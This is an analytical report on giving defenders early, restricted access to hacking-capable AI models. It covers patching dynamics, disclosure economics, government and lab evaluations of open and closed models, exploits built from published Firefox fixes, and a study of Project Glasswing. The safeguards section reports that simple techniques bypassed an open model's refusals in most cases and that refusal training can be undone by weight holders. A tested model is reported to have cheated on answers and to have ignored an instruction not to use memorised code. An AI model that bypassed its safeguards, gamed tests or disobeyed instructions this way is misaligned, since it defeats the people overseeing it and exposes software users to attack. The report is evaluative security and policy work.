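Programmers keep adding flaws. If they add ν a month to a stock of *N*, then d*N*/d*t* = ν − μ*N*, and the stock settles at ν/μ instead of zero. Starting from 1,000 flaws, with 50 new ones a month and a three-month half-life, about 410 are open after six months, and the number never falls below about 216, however long the head start. With a twelve-month half-life, about 960 are still open after six months. Defenders do have the advantage of seeing new code first, and they can use the model to check it before release, but that requires permanent access to good tools rather than a few months' lead.

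Researchers have long disagreed about whether old software ever runs out of flaws. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) summarises the main evidence. Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD through 15 releases over 7.5 years and found that people reported flaws in its original code less and less often, though the median flaw had survived for at least 2.6 years. Rescorla found no such slowdown in two web servers and concluded that finding and fixing flaws might not improve security much.

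Better tools also increase the number of flaws that people can find. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026), a study of the Linux kernel, reports that the recent rise in discoveries was at least as strong in code eight to ten years old as in recent code. Earlier methods had evidently missed flaws even in the oldest code. Exponential growth, with a doubling every 170 to 220 days, and a curve that levels off fit the weekly counts for 2026 equally well, so it is too early to tell whether the undiscovered flaws are running out. A head start may therefore be needed again with the next model, which will find flaws that the previous one missed.

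A constant repair rate is also an optimistic assumption when many flaws are discovered at once. A team that can write 50 fixes a month will write 300 in six months, whether the AI model has found 400 flaws or 4,000. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models repair as a queue and adds that an overloaded team becomes worse at identifying the dangerous flaws. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) assumes that the longer a flaw stays unpatched, the more attackers work on it. In that model, discovery and patching are separate bottlenecks, and faster patching can compensate for slow discovery only up to a point.

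Users then have to install the fixes. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses an exponential curve for this stage too, based on evidence that about half of all vulnerabilities have half of their patches installed within about 100 days. If writing the fixes takes equally long, and each stage proceeds at rate μ, the share of machines still exposed is

(1 + μ*L*)·exp(−μ*L*).

After six months, the figure is 64%. The one-stage formula would have given 28%, which the two-stage process takes a year to reach.

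Even this may be too hopeful, because some users never install a fix. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) examined flaws in a large collection of Java software, where one library often depends on many others. Developers had fixed the latest version of every affected downstream library for only 9% of the flaws. For 39%, they were still publishing new affected versions when the researchers collected their data.

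Some fixes also fail. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had AI models repair software in test environments and then attacked it again. After a repair had stopped the original exploit, a different exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals (18%). The intervals were not independent, so this is only a rough guide to how often repairs fail. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that companies with early access to Mythos Preview fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, but Mosk could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

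### When both sides get faster

Attackers already have older models, but the head-start formula treats them as absent until they catch up. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) includes such attackers in a game where a developer first decides how long to give a defender exclusive access to a new model. The defender and an attacker then race on up to three flaws, each taking one action a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and installation then takes nine more weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can also work backwards from a patch once it is out.

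The researchers estimated each step's chance of success in a given week with different models. Adding up the average waiting times for a single flaw shows why it matters who gets the new model.

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
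| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up both but doubles the attacker's lead, from about 1.5 weeks to about 3. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead. In the full game, attacks became about a quarter more frequent when both sides moved from GPT‑4o to Mythos Preview. Keeping the new model from everyone also leaves both sides with the same model. The developer's best policy was a private window of 24 weeks, which cut attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release.

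The 24-week figure depends too much on the model's assumptions to serve as a recommendation. The optimal window is 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 with two, and it varies with a penalty for delay that Landolt and colleagues had to choose themselves. The success rates come from GPT‑5.1 role-playing a panel of five security experts who read test results. The finding that some private window is better than none is more robust, since it held in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied those rates. But the game leaves out rival developers and leaks, so it overstates the benefit of a head start.

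### What the economics of disclosure adds

Security researchers faced a smaller version of this problem long before AI, since someone who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell and when to tell everyone else. A common rule gives the software's maker 90 days, sometimes with 30 more, before the finder publishes. Landolt and colleagues trace the standard economic argument for such deadlines to Arora, Telang and Xu's *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). Without a deadline, a company patches too slowly because its customers bear much of the cost of an attack. Immediate publication leaves those customers without a patch, and permanent secrecy removes the pressure to write one, so the best deadline lies somewhere in between. The same reasoning suggests that a developer should set an end date for its early partners' head start, because a partner who expects to stay ahead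 indefinitely has less reason to hurry.

Publishing also gives attackers information. In Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only when zero-days are easy for attackers to find, because otherwise disclosure may reveal a flaw they would never have found. AI makes the search easier, which strengthens the case for publishing fixes, but it also shortens the time attackers need to turn a published fix into an exploit. Publishing fixes quickly therefore helps mainly where users install them soon after release.

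*Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) studied a business that resembles tiered access more closely. Firms such as iDefense bought flaws from researchers and warned their subscribers. The paper compared such a firm with CERT, a coordinator that received voluntary reports and warned everyone for free. In its model, a researcher and a hacker race to find one flaw. If the hacker finds it first, every user is exposed. If the researcher does, subscribers can protect themselves, and whether everyone else is protected depends on what the firm does next.

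The firm has a reason to leak the flaw. Without a leak, a subscription helps only if the hacker would later have found the flaw anyway. A leak makes everyone without a subscription a target, so the firm can charge more for one. At the most profitable price in the model, only the third of users with the most to lose subscribe.

Users therefore almost always lose more with such a firm than with CERT alone, even when nobody would have reported anything to CERT. A firm that cannot leak does better than CERT only where voluntary reports are rare. In that case, the best arrangement is a publicly funded body that pays researchers and warns everyone. Paying researchers also leads hackers to put less effort into a race they expect to lose.

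An AI developer has no such direct interest in attacks on outsiders, and the partners in Project Glasswing repair software that millions of non-members use. In this respect the programme is more like the publicly funded body than the subscription firm. A security company that gets early access and sells protection to its own customers is more worrying, because fear of AI-driven attacks helps its sales. The model is not evidence that any such company has leaked, but it suggests that access agreements should limit what members may do with the flaws they find.

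In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Shevlane and Dafoe extend the question from software flaws to AI research. Publication tends to help defenders more when attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway and when defenders can act on it effectively. Software often meets the second condition, because a single patch can protect millions of machines, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same for AI research in general. No patch can stop people from believing a convincing fraud. For a biology model, μ depends on how quickly countries can build disease monitoring or develop vaccines, and a six-month head start may achieve very little.

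### Priority for defenders

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues for differential access on the grounds that capable attackers can get around restrictions by using open models just behind the frontier, stealing better ones or building their own. If a developer refuses dangerous requests from everyone, defenders lose the model's help while these attackers keep improving, a danger the institute calls an "offensive overhang". The institute therefore gives defenders priority under all three of its access settings. It suggests that a trusted operator could keep the model and run the tests for important organisations with weak security teams. This answers the objection that only large technology companies can use such a model well.

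The main reply is that restricting access also leaves out some defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a country whose adversaries attack with frontier AI while its own defenders lack equivalent tools because of price, missing infrastructure or another state's export decision. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, attackers find substitutes at rate λS and excluded defenders at rate λD, and restriction gives attackers a net advantage in access over those defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. For example, if attackers need four months on average and excluded defenders need ten, attackers typically get access six months earlier.

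Restriction may still be worthwhile because it also keeps the model from opportunists who would misuse an easy tool but would never look for a substitute. Repairs to shared software also protect people without access to the model, but they don't protect a program that a hospital or water company has written for itself. Differential access is therefore least effective where defenders depend on their own unusual systems.

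### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner accepts that dangerous capabilities will spread and focuses on the time before they do. The first model to reach a given level may need an enormous computing cluster, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, and within a couple of years a gaming computer may be enough. Keeping a fixed capability scarce forever therefore requires monitoring more and more people and works less and less well. Toner calls the period between a clear forecast of a capability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Developers can lengthen it by testing early for dangerous abilities and by delaying wide release.

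This idea is broader than a head start with a model. Much of the preparation needs no AI, such as training power company staff, planning for recovery after a large attack or stockpiling protective equipment. In the formula, such work mostly raises μ. Cutting the half-life from twelve months to six during a six-month buffer lowers the share still open from 71% to 50%, as much as doubling the buffer would. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

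Toner concedes that a buffer may be too short to do much in. Several threats might arrive at once, critical systems might prove very hard to change, or a new technique might suddenly make models that are already widespread much better at hacking. Someone who expects these things might prefer to restrict access for as long as possible, but that helps only if the restrictions work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI models have no comparable bottleneck once their parameters are public. If a buffer is too short, that is a reason to prepare faster and perhaps to delay release further, but a poor reason to rely on keeping the capability scarce.

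### A later and larger shock

Advocates of gradual broad release argue that withholding a capability does not eliminate it. A lack of early misuse may cause complacency, they say, and companies eventually face a model several steps better than any they have dealt with. With frequent small releases, people would have met weaker attacks first and learned from them.

Whether one large step in capability is worse than several small ones depends on how harm grows with the size of the step. Suppose harm equals the square of the gap between what attackers can do and what defenders have prepared for. If defenders fully adjust between releases, two releases that each open a gap of 1 cause 2 units of harm in total, while one release that opens a gap of 2 causes 4. If harm instead equaled the gap, both approaches would cause 2.

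This comparison changes if defenders prepare during the wait. Even if harm grows with the square of the gap, the large release causes no more harm than the two small ones once defenders have closed 29% of the gap beforehand, because (2 × 0.71)² is about 2. In the head-start formula, a six-month head start with a twelve-month half-life closes just that much. The argument is therefore strong against a developer that withholds a model from everyone and does nothing else, but much weaker against one whose partners are repairing software. It also assumes that people would learn from early attacks quickly enough to be ready for the next release. A developer can let people gain some of that experience without supplying the most dangerous tools, as Anthropic tried to do by selling Fable 5 with security work blocked.

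### Announcements that invite imitation

A developer that announces that its model is too dangerous to release also tells its rivals that such a model is possible. They may then invest more in matching it, and some people will see the restriction as a challenge. The best-known case is GPT‑2, a language model that OpenAI released in steps during 2019 because it feared misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe recount how students replicated it to show that the delay was futile. Restriction can therefore motivate imitators, but competent researchers might well have copied such a prominent model even if OpenAI had released it normally.

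An announcement that speeds up imitation shortens the head start, *L*. With a three-month half-life, cutting the head start from six months to four raises the share of flaws still open when it ends from 25% to 40%. But secrecy slows repair. A developer can hardly enlist dozens of companies and open-source projects without word getting out, and users who don't know about the danger have less reason to install updates. In this example, secrecy leaves more flaws open than the announcement does if it lengthens the half-life from three months to more than four and a half. Developers could also announce the danger while withholding the technical details that would help imitators most. The risk of imitation seems to be a stronger reason for care about what a developer publishes than for silence about the programme.

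### What to measure

Each of these arguments depends on something that researchers could in principle measure. The next section covers one part of *L*, the lag between restricted and open-weight models.

| Argument | Quantity to measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders should get the model first | Share of exposed machines with a working fix installed when attackers get a similar model | Much higher than after a simultaneous release |
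| Restriction harms excluded defenders | Time that attackers and excluded defenders each need to find a substitute | Attackers are faster |
| Society should use the adaptation buffer | Time from a clear forecast to wide availability, compared with the time that protective measures take | The measures finish first |
| Withholding causes a larger shock | Harm after large and small jumps in what the public can use, given equal preparation | Harm grows faster than the size of the jump |
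| Announcements invite imitation | Time rivals need to match restricted models that developers announced, compared with similar models that they kept quiet or released normally | Rivals match the announced ones sooner |

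## Laboratory tests of restricted and open models

The head start *L* lasts until attackers can get a model about as good as the restricted one, and laboratory tests are the main way to estimate when that happens. Testers put a model in a sealed environment, give it a target and record how far its attack gets. Much of the published evidence comes from two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither sells models, but they aren't entirely detached. AISI depends on developers for access to unreleased versions, and CAISI builds its main charts around the competition between American and Chinese models.

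### What Mythos Preview could do that other models could not

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about twenty machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

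GPT‑5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public with safeguards, soon matched this result, taking over the network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, but with so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done.

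ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, separates the models more clearly. It contains 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the percentage of 16 milestones it reaches, from triggering a crash to running any code an attacker chooses. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores for four models on this benchmark and on a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text.

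| Model | Who could use it | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Vetted organisations | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT‑5.5 | The public, with safeguards | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public, with safeguards | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM‑5.2 | Anyone, as an open-weight model | 21.4 | 39.3 |

CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of the three closed models for these tests, so the scores measure what the models can do, not what the public could get from them. GPT‑5.5's lead on the puzzles is within the margin of error, but Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench exceeds it and was largest at the top milestone. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview reached that milestone on 21 of the 41 flaws, and The Decoder reports that GPT‑5.5 reached it on two.

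The size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT‑5.5 depends on who runs the test. According to The Decoder, the benchmark's own scoreboard lists Mythos Preview at 9.90 of 16 milestones (62%) and GPT‑5.5 at 5.51 (34%), a gap of about 28 percentage points. CAISI's version of the same test showed a gap of about 17 points.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT‑5.5 was about three months ahead. According to Epoch AI, some people had seen no difference between the two because they were comparing GPT‑5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, often on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

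Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws. Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding flaws that was still hard enough to separate the best models. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. So the restriction on Mythos Preview probably withheld mainly the ability to build complete exploits. That is a fairly good thing to withhold, since attackers need exploits, while defenders can often work without them. But defenders do lose a way to prove that a flaw is real and avoid chasing false alarms.

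### How testers turn scores into months

The simplest way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to find the closed model with the same score and count the months between the two releases. AISI did this in July 2026 with 70 short hacking tasks. GLM‑5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, GLM‑5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. These two results produced the "4 to 7 months" in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks.

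Matching gets harder when models have taken different tests. CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, its odds are 1 to 4. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 4 on the same task and solves it 71% of the time.

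Once every model has a score on the same scale, the lag is how long ago the best closed model had the best open model's current score. If closed models improve by a steady *g* points a month and the best open model is *D* points behind, the lag is *D*/*g* months. For example, if the open model is 200 points behind and closed models gain 40 points a month, the lag is five months.

| Tester | What it compared | Lag of open models |
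|---|---|---|
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM‑5.2 and DeepSeek V4‑Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM‑5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM‑5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

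The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the general figure comes from its index of overall ability. CAISI's results imply that open models are closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, and Epoch AI's imply the reverse. A difference of two months between testers therefore means little, and Epoch AI's higher figure in October is weak evidence that the gap had widened since July. The narrowing since 2025 is more believable because AISI made both the earlier and later measurements.

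AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks leading models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks about 55% as long, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about 36% as long. AISI adds that Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 both exceeded this trend, and that it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster one.

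### How long Mythos Preview's abilities stayed scarce

This kind of lag measures the age of the closed model that open models have just matched. A developer considering a restriction needs to know how long its newest model will stay ahead. The two numbers are equal when progress is steady, but Mythos Preview was a jump ahead of the earlier trend. If open models trail that trend by four to seven months and Mythos Preview came seven months ahead of it, open models would match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027.

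In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before its Chinese developer, Moonshot, published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model took over The Last Ones, a weakly defended test network, in one of ten attempts, little more than three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. But Kimi K3 scored only 32% on ExploitBench and reached the top milestone on none of the benchmark's 41 flaws, while the best closed models reached it on about 20. The ability to take over a weakly defended network was no longer scarce, but the ability to build complete exploits still was.

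Z.ai's next model, GLM‑5.3, came out in August. CAISI assessed it on 17 September and judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). These researchers, who work at Anthropic, went further and wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview had now arrived. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM‑5.3 more than twice as good as GLM‑5.2 at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) from the news site 日本時事新聞. Twice GLM‑5.2's score on ExploitBench would be about 43, slightly above GPT‑5.5 and well below Mythos Preview, though the Japanese result may not carry over directly to that benchmark.

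Z.ai also ran its own ExploitBench test of GLM‑5.3. According to its model page, *GLM-5.3*, the company counted everything the model achieved on each task across three "revisions", which tends to raise the score. Z.ai's figure is therefore not comparable with CAISI's 57.2 for Mythos Preview.

The security company Irregular tested GLM‑5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Mythos Preview had succeeded in 29.2% of its runs on the same benchmark. If Irregular used the same scenarios and ran each equally often, GLM‑5.3 succeeded in at most 3/13 of its runs, or 23%, and probably in far fewer. Irregular had seen a similar improvement begin in closed models with GPT‑5.2 in December 2025,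 eight months before GLM‑5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also describes GLM‑5.3 as still behind the leading models.

Z.ai and Anthropic, the companies with the most at stake, both gain if GLM‑5.3 looks close to Mythos. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented it as a challenge to restricted access, and Anthropic can cite it as proof that its warnings were right and that a free competitor is dangerous. Tests by others support the more modest conclusion that by August 2026 anyone could download a model that sometimes carries out a complex attack from start to finish, but less reliably than Mythos Preview did in April. Whether defenders had lost their head start by then depends on what they were protecting, since an attacker needs only a model good enough for the target, not one equal to Mythos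 Preview.

### Exploits from published fixes

Epoch AI tested how well an open model could use published security fixes as clues for attacks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM‑5.3 attack six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model had up to 48 hours and could use only information that was public on the release date, including fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published in its code but not yet shipped to users. The researchers counted a success if merely visiting a web page let the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer.

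GLM‑5.3 succeeded against all six versions, using about $1,000 of computing for each. Its fastest success took 12 hours. Firefox ships updates every week, so an attacker with this setup would have had several days to use the exploit before the next update. Building the setup was far more expensive, and the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000. That would deter a casual criminal, but an organised group would pay it only once and could then attack one release after another.

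Six successes in six tests are too few to show that success is nearly certain, since even independent tests could produce that result with a true success rate of about 61%. These tests were not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on one additional, previously unreported flaw. Mozilla repaired it on 27 October, after the researchers disclosed it, which should make the next attempt harder.

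Similar attempts on Chrome cost around $100,000 and all failed. Ament and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from this, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. The different results for the two browsers show that a model's success depends on the target as well as on the model.

Anthropic had earlier tested closed models on Firefox. It had them try to build exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in one version of the browser, all of which were fixed in the next. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview then produced working exploits in the same test. Ament and colleagues note that Anthropic has also shown that a Mythos model can work from Windows patches, even though Microsoft does not publish the source code. Nobody at Epoch AI has tried this with an open model. If an open model succeeds, companies will no longer be able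 to rely on unpublished source code to hide what a patch fixes.

In the Firefox runs, Mozilla's own fixes pointed GLM‑5.3 to the flaws, so it did not have to be as good as Mythos Preview at finding them. Vetted defenders can avoid giving such clues by keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend. They do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

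### Safeguards on open and closed models

Open models refused no tasks in most of these tests, which makes their capability matter more. GLM‑5.2 refused most of the thirty openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, but none of ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, which showed no sign of bad intent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM‑5.2 also refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. Kimi K3 attempted every task AISI and CAISI gave it, and GLM‑5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios. Epoch AI's researchers described their Firefox work to the model as a security exercise, and it refused none of their requests.

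Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained GLM‑5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past such protections in 64% to 100% of cases. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic designed and ran this comparison, and its own model did better, so the exact percentages warrant some caution. Claude's resistance to simple techniques is also weak evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker with better ones. But the direction of the result agrees with what the government testers and Irregular found. People who download a model can run it without its outer filters. Refusal training is part of the weights, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. Even if GLM‑5.3 had scored perfectly in Anthropic's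 test, its refusals would therefore have protected only against people who don't modify the model.

The developer of an open model could instead remove material about cyberattacks before training, so that the model can do less that it would need to refuse. This would probably work poorly for hacking, which relies heavily on general programming skill that no developer wants to remove. Someone with enough attack material and computing power might also train the model further to restore what was left out. Data removal may work better for subjects that depend more on specific facts.

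### From the laboratory to real attackers

The simulated networks are easier to attack than most real ones. In The Last Ones, the attacker starts inside the network, a complete route to the goal is guaranteed to exist, no security staff are watching, and noisy mistakes are not penalized. The missing penalty matters most for models that succeed only occasionally. If a model succeeds one time in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success, but on a defended network the first failure may well set off an alarm and end the attempt.

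Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. AISI stops each run at a fixed budget, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A skilled group would adapt a model to its own purposes and give it better tools. Low prices also help attackers. At advertised rates, a full run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM‑5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4‑Pro, though DeepSeek made the least progress of the three.

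Memory can distort the results in the other direction. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM‑5.3 look for them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, sometimes for an early clue and sometimes to confirm what it had already found. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when told not to. Closed models also remember code, so this need not distort the lag between open and closed models very much. But a high score on well-known software may not carry over to a company's in-house software.

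It is hard to infer from a model's test score how much crime will follow. Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most of the criminal economy is not held back by any single task. He sees a greater danger in a private agent that helps a little with everything, from breaking in to moving through the victim's network. If he is right, ExploitBench measures a skill that many criminals don't need. A criminal who makes money from stolen passwords, for example, may gain nothing from a better browser exploit. Open models could then increase misuse long before they match Mythos Preview. To settle this, researchers would have to give similar groups of people different models and compare what they achieve, but AISI, CAISI and Irregular measured what a model achieves alone.

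## Project Glasswing as a natural experiment

Project Glasswing offers some evidence on two things laboratory tests cannot show: how much software defenders repair with a model, and whether attackers then find fewer openings. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to some of the world's largest software makers, while ownership rules that predated the model kept Chinese firms from getting it. Economists call this a natural experiment because circumstances sort firms into groups much as a trial would, though not at random. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used this split in the most detailed study of the programme so far, which appeared in November 2026.

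### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares how much the Glasswing firms changed after the launch with how much other firms changed over the same period. A before-and-after comparison of the Glasswing firms alone would mix the effect of Mythos Preview with the effects of everything else that changed in spring 2026, such as better public models. Comparing them with other firms only after the launch would also mislead, because Microsoft, a Glasswing firm, publishes far more flaws than most companies in any month.

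Rough totals from Mosk's tables are enough to make this comparison. In the six months before the launch, the average Glasswing firm published 29.2 flaws a month. After getting access, it published 115.5 a month, or 3.96 times as many. The combined total for all Chinese firms rose from 157.2 a month to 192.7, or 1.23 times as many. If the Glasswing firms' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the Chinese rate, access multiplied them by 3.96/1.23, or about 3.2.

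That "if" carries the whole method. Nobody can observe the Glasswing firms without Mythos Preview, so a researcher can only check whether the two groups moved together beforehand. Mosk's main equation is

log(1 + *N*ᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β·Glasswingᵢ·Postₜ + εᵢₜ,

where *N*ᵢₜ is the number of flaws that firm *i* published in month *t*. The term αᵢ absorbs whatever is constant about a firm, such as its size, and δₜ absorbs whatever affects all firms in a given month. What remains is β, the extra growth of firms with access, and exp(β) turns it into a multiplier.

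### The firms and the data

The study covers 177,104 vulnerabilities that became public between January 2024 and October 2026. All but 720 have a CVE identifier, a number in the international catalogue of software flaws. The rest appear only in China's national database. CVE records name the affected products and sometimes the finder. Mosk used these records, vendors' acknowledgements and other sources to identify a finder for 73% of the CVEs. Two catalogues of known attacks give the date each exploitation became public.

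Thirteen firms count as having access: the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers, none of which could join at any point. As a check, Mosk used 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and several banks. That comparison stops in May 2026 because Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June without naming them.

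### Disclosures more than doubled

The main estimate of β is 0.784, so firms with access published about 2.2 times as many flaws as they would have without it, or roughly 36 more per firm each month. This estimate is lower than the rough calculation because the regression weights every firm equally, while the totals are mostly driven by Microsoft and Google, which each published around 600 flaws a month over the summer.

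Adding 1 before taking the logarithm keeps months in which a firm published nothing, but it also understates growth at firms that publish few flaws, and the average Chinese firm published only 0.6 a month. If better AI tools had doubled everyone's disclosures, log(1 + *N*) would have risen by about 0.68 at a firm with 29 a month and by about 0.32 at a firm with 0.6, and the difference would have appeared in the estimate as an effect of Mythos Preview. Mosk also ran a Poisson regression, which avoids this problem by comparing proportional growth directly. It gives a multiplier of 3.1, close to the rough calculation.

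| Version of the test | Estimated change in disclosures |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, against 267 Chinese firms | +119% |
| Poisson regression | +211% |
| Only the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms | about +90% |
| Leaving out Google | +100% |
| Allowing the Glasswing firms their own growth trend | +99% |
| Separating out access to Claude Opus 4.6 | +63% |
| Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | +40% |
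| Pretending the launch came in April 2025 | −3% |

The increase included high-impact flaws, which rose about two and a half times. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, roughly doubled. So did flaws that an attacker can exploit over the network without a password.

The firms were also not just publishing a backlog of old reports. A vendor reserves a CVE number when it accepts a report and publishes the record later. The median wait between the two fell from 75 days to 22, whereas publishing a backlog would have raised it.

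### How much of the rise was Mythos Preview

Chinese firms could not use Anthropic's other models or GPT‑5.5 either, so the main estimate measures the effect of access to a set of American models, of which Mythos Preview was the strongest. When Mosk separated out Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, the estimated effect fell from 119% to 63%. That test probably understates the effect of Mythos Preview, because it attributes any effect in March to Opus 4.6, even though the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview then. No such test can separate out the effects of Opus 4.7 and GPT‑5.5, because both came out within three weeks of the launch.

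The names of the finders support the same conclusion. Firms' own security teams went from about 4 finds a month to 32, which accounts for a third of the rise and is the best evidence that Mythos Preview mattered. But finds by individuals with no listed employer tripled, from about 11 to 33 per firm, and account for another quarter. These people are unlikely to have had Mythos Preview, and many were probably using public models.

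The 26 non-Chinese firms could use the same public models, so comparing with them better isolates the effect of Mythos Preview. In that comparison, the increase was only 40%, and it was barely distinguishable from chance in one of Mosk's two tests. The short window explains part of this, since many flaws found in April and May would not yet have been public. Even in the comparison with Chinese firms, the estimates for the first two months were only 27% and 68% above February.

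The check also has a flaw that hides some of the effect. In April, Anthropic gave access to more than forty organisations that it did not name, evidently including some of the 26 firms. In its May progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, Anthropic cited Cloudflare as a partner that had found 2,000 bugs, but Mosk counts Cloudflare among the firms without access. For Mythos Preview alone, 40% is therefore probably too low and 119% too high.

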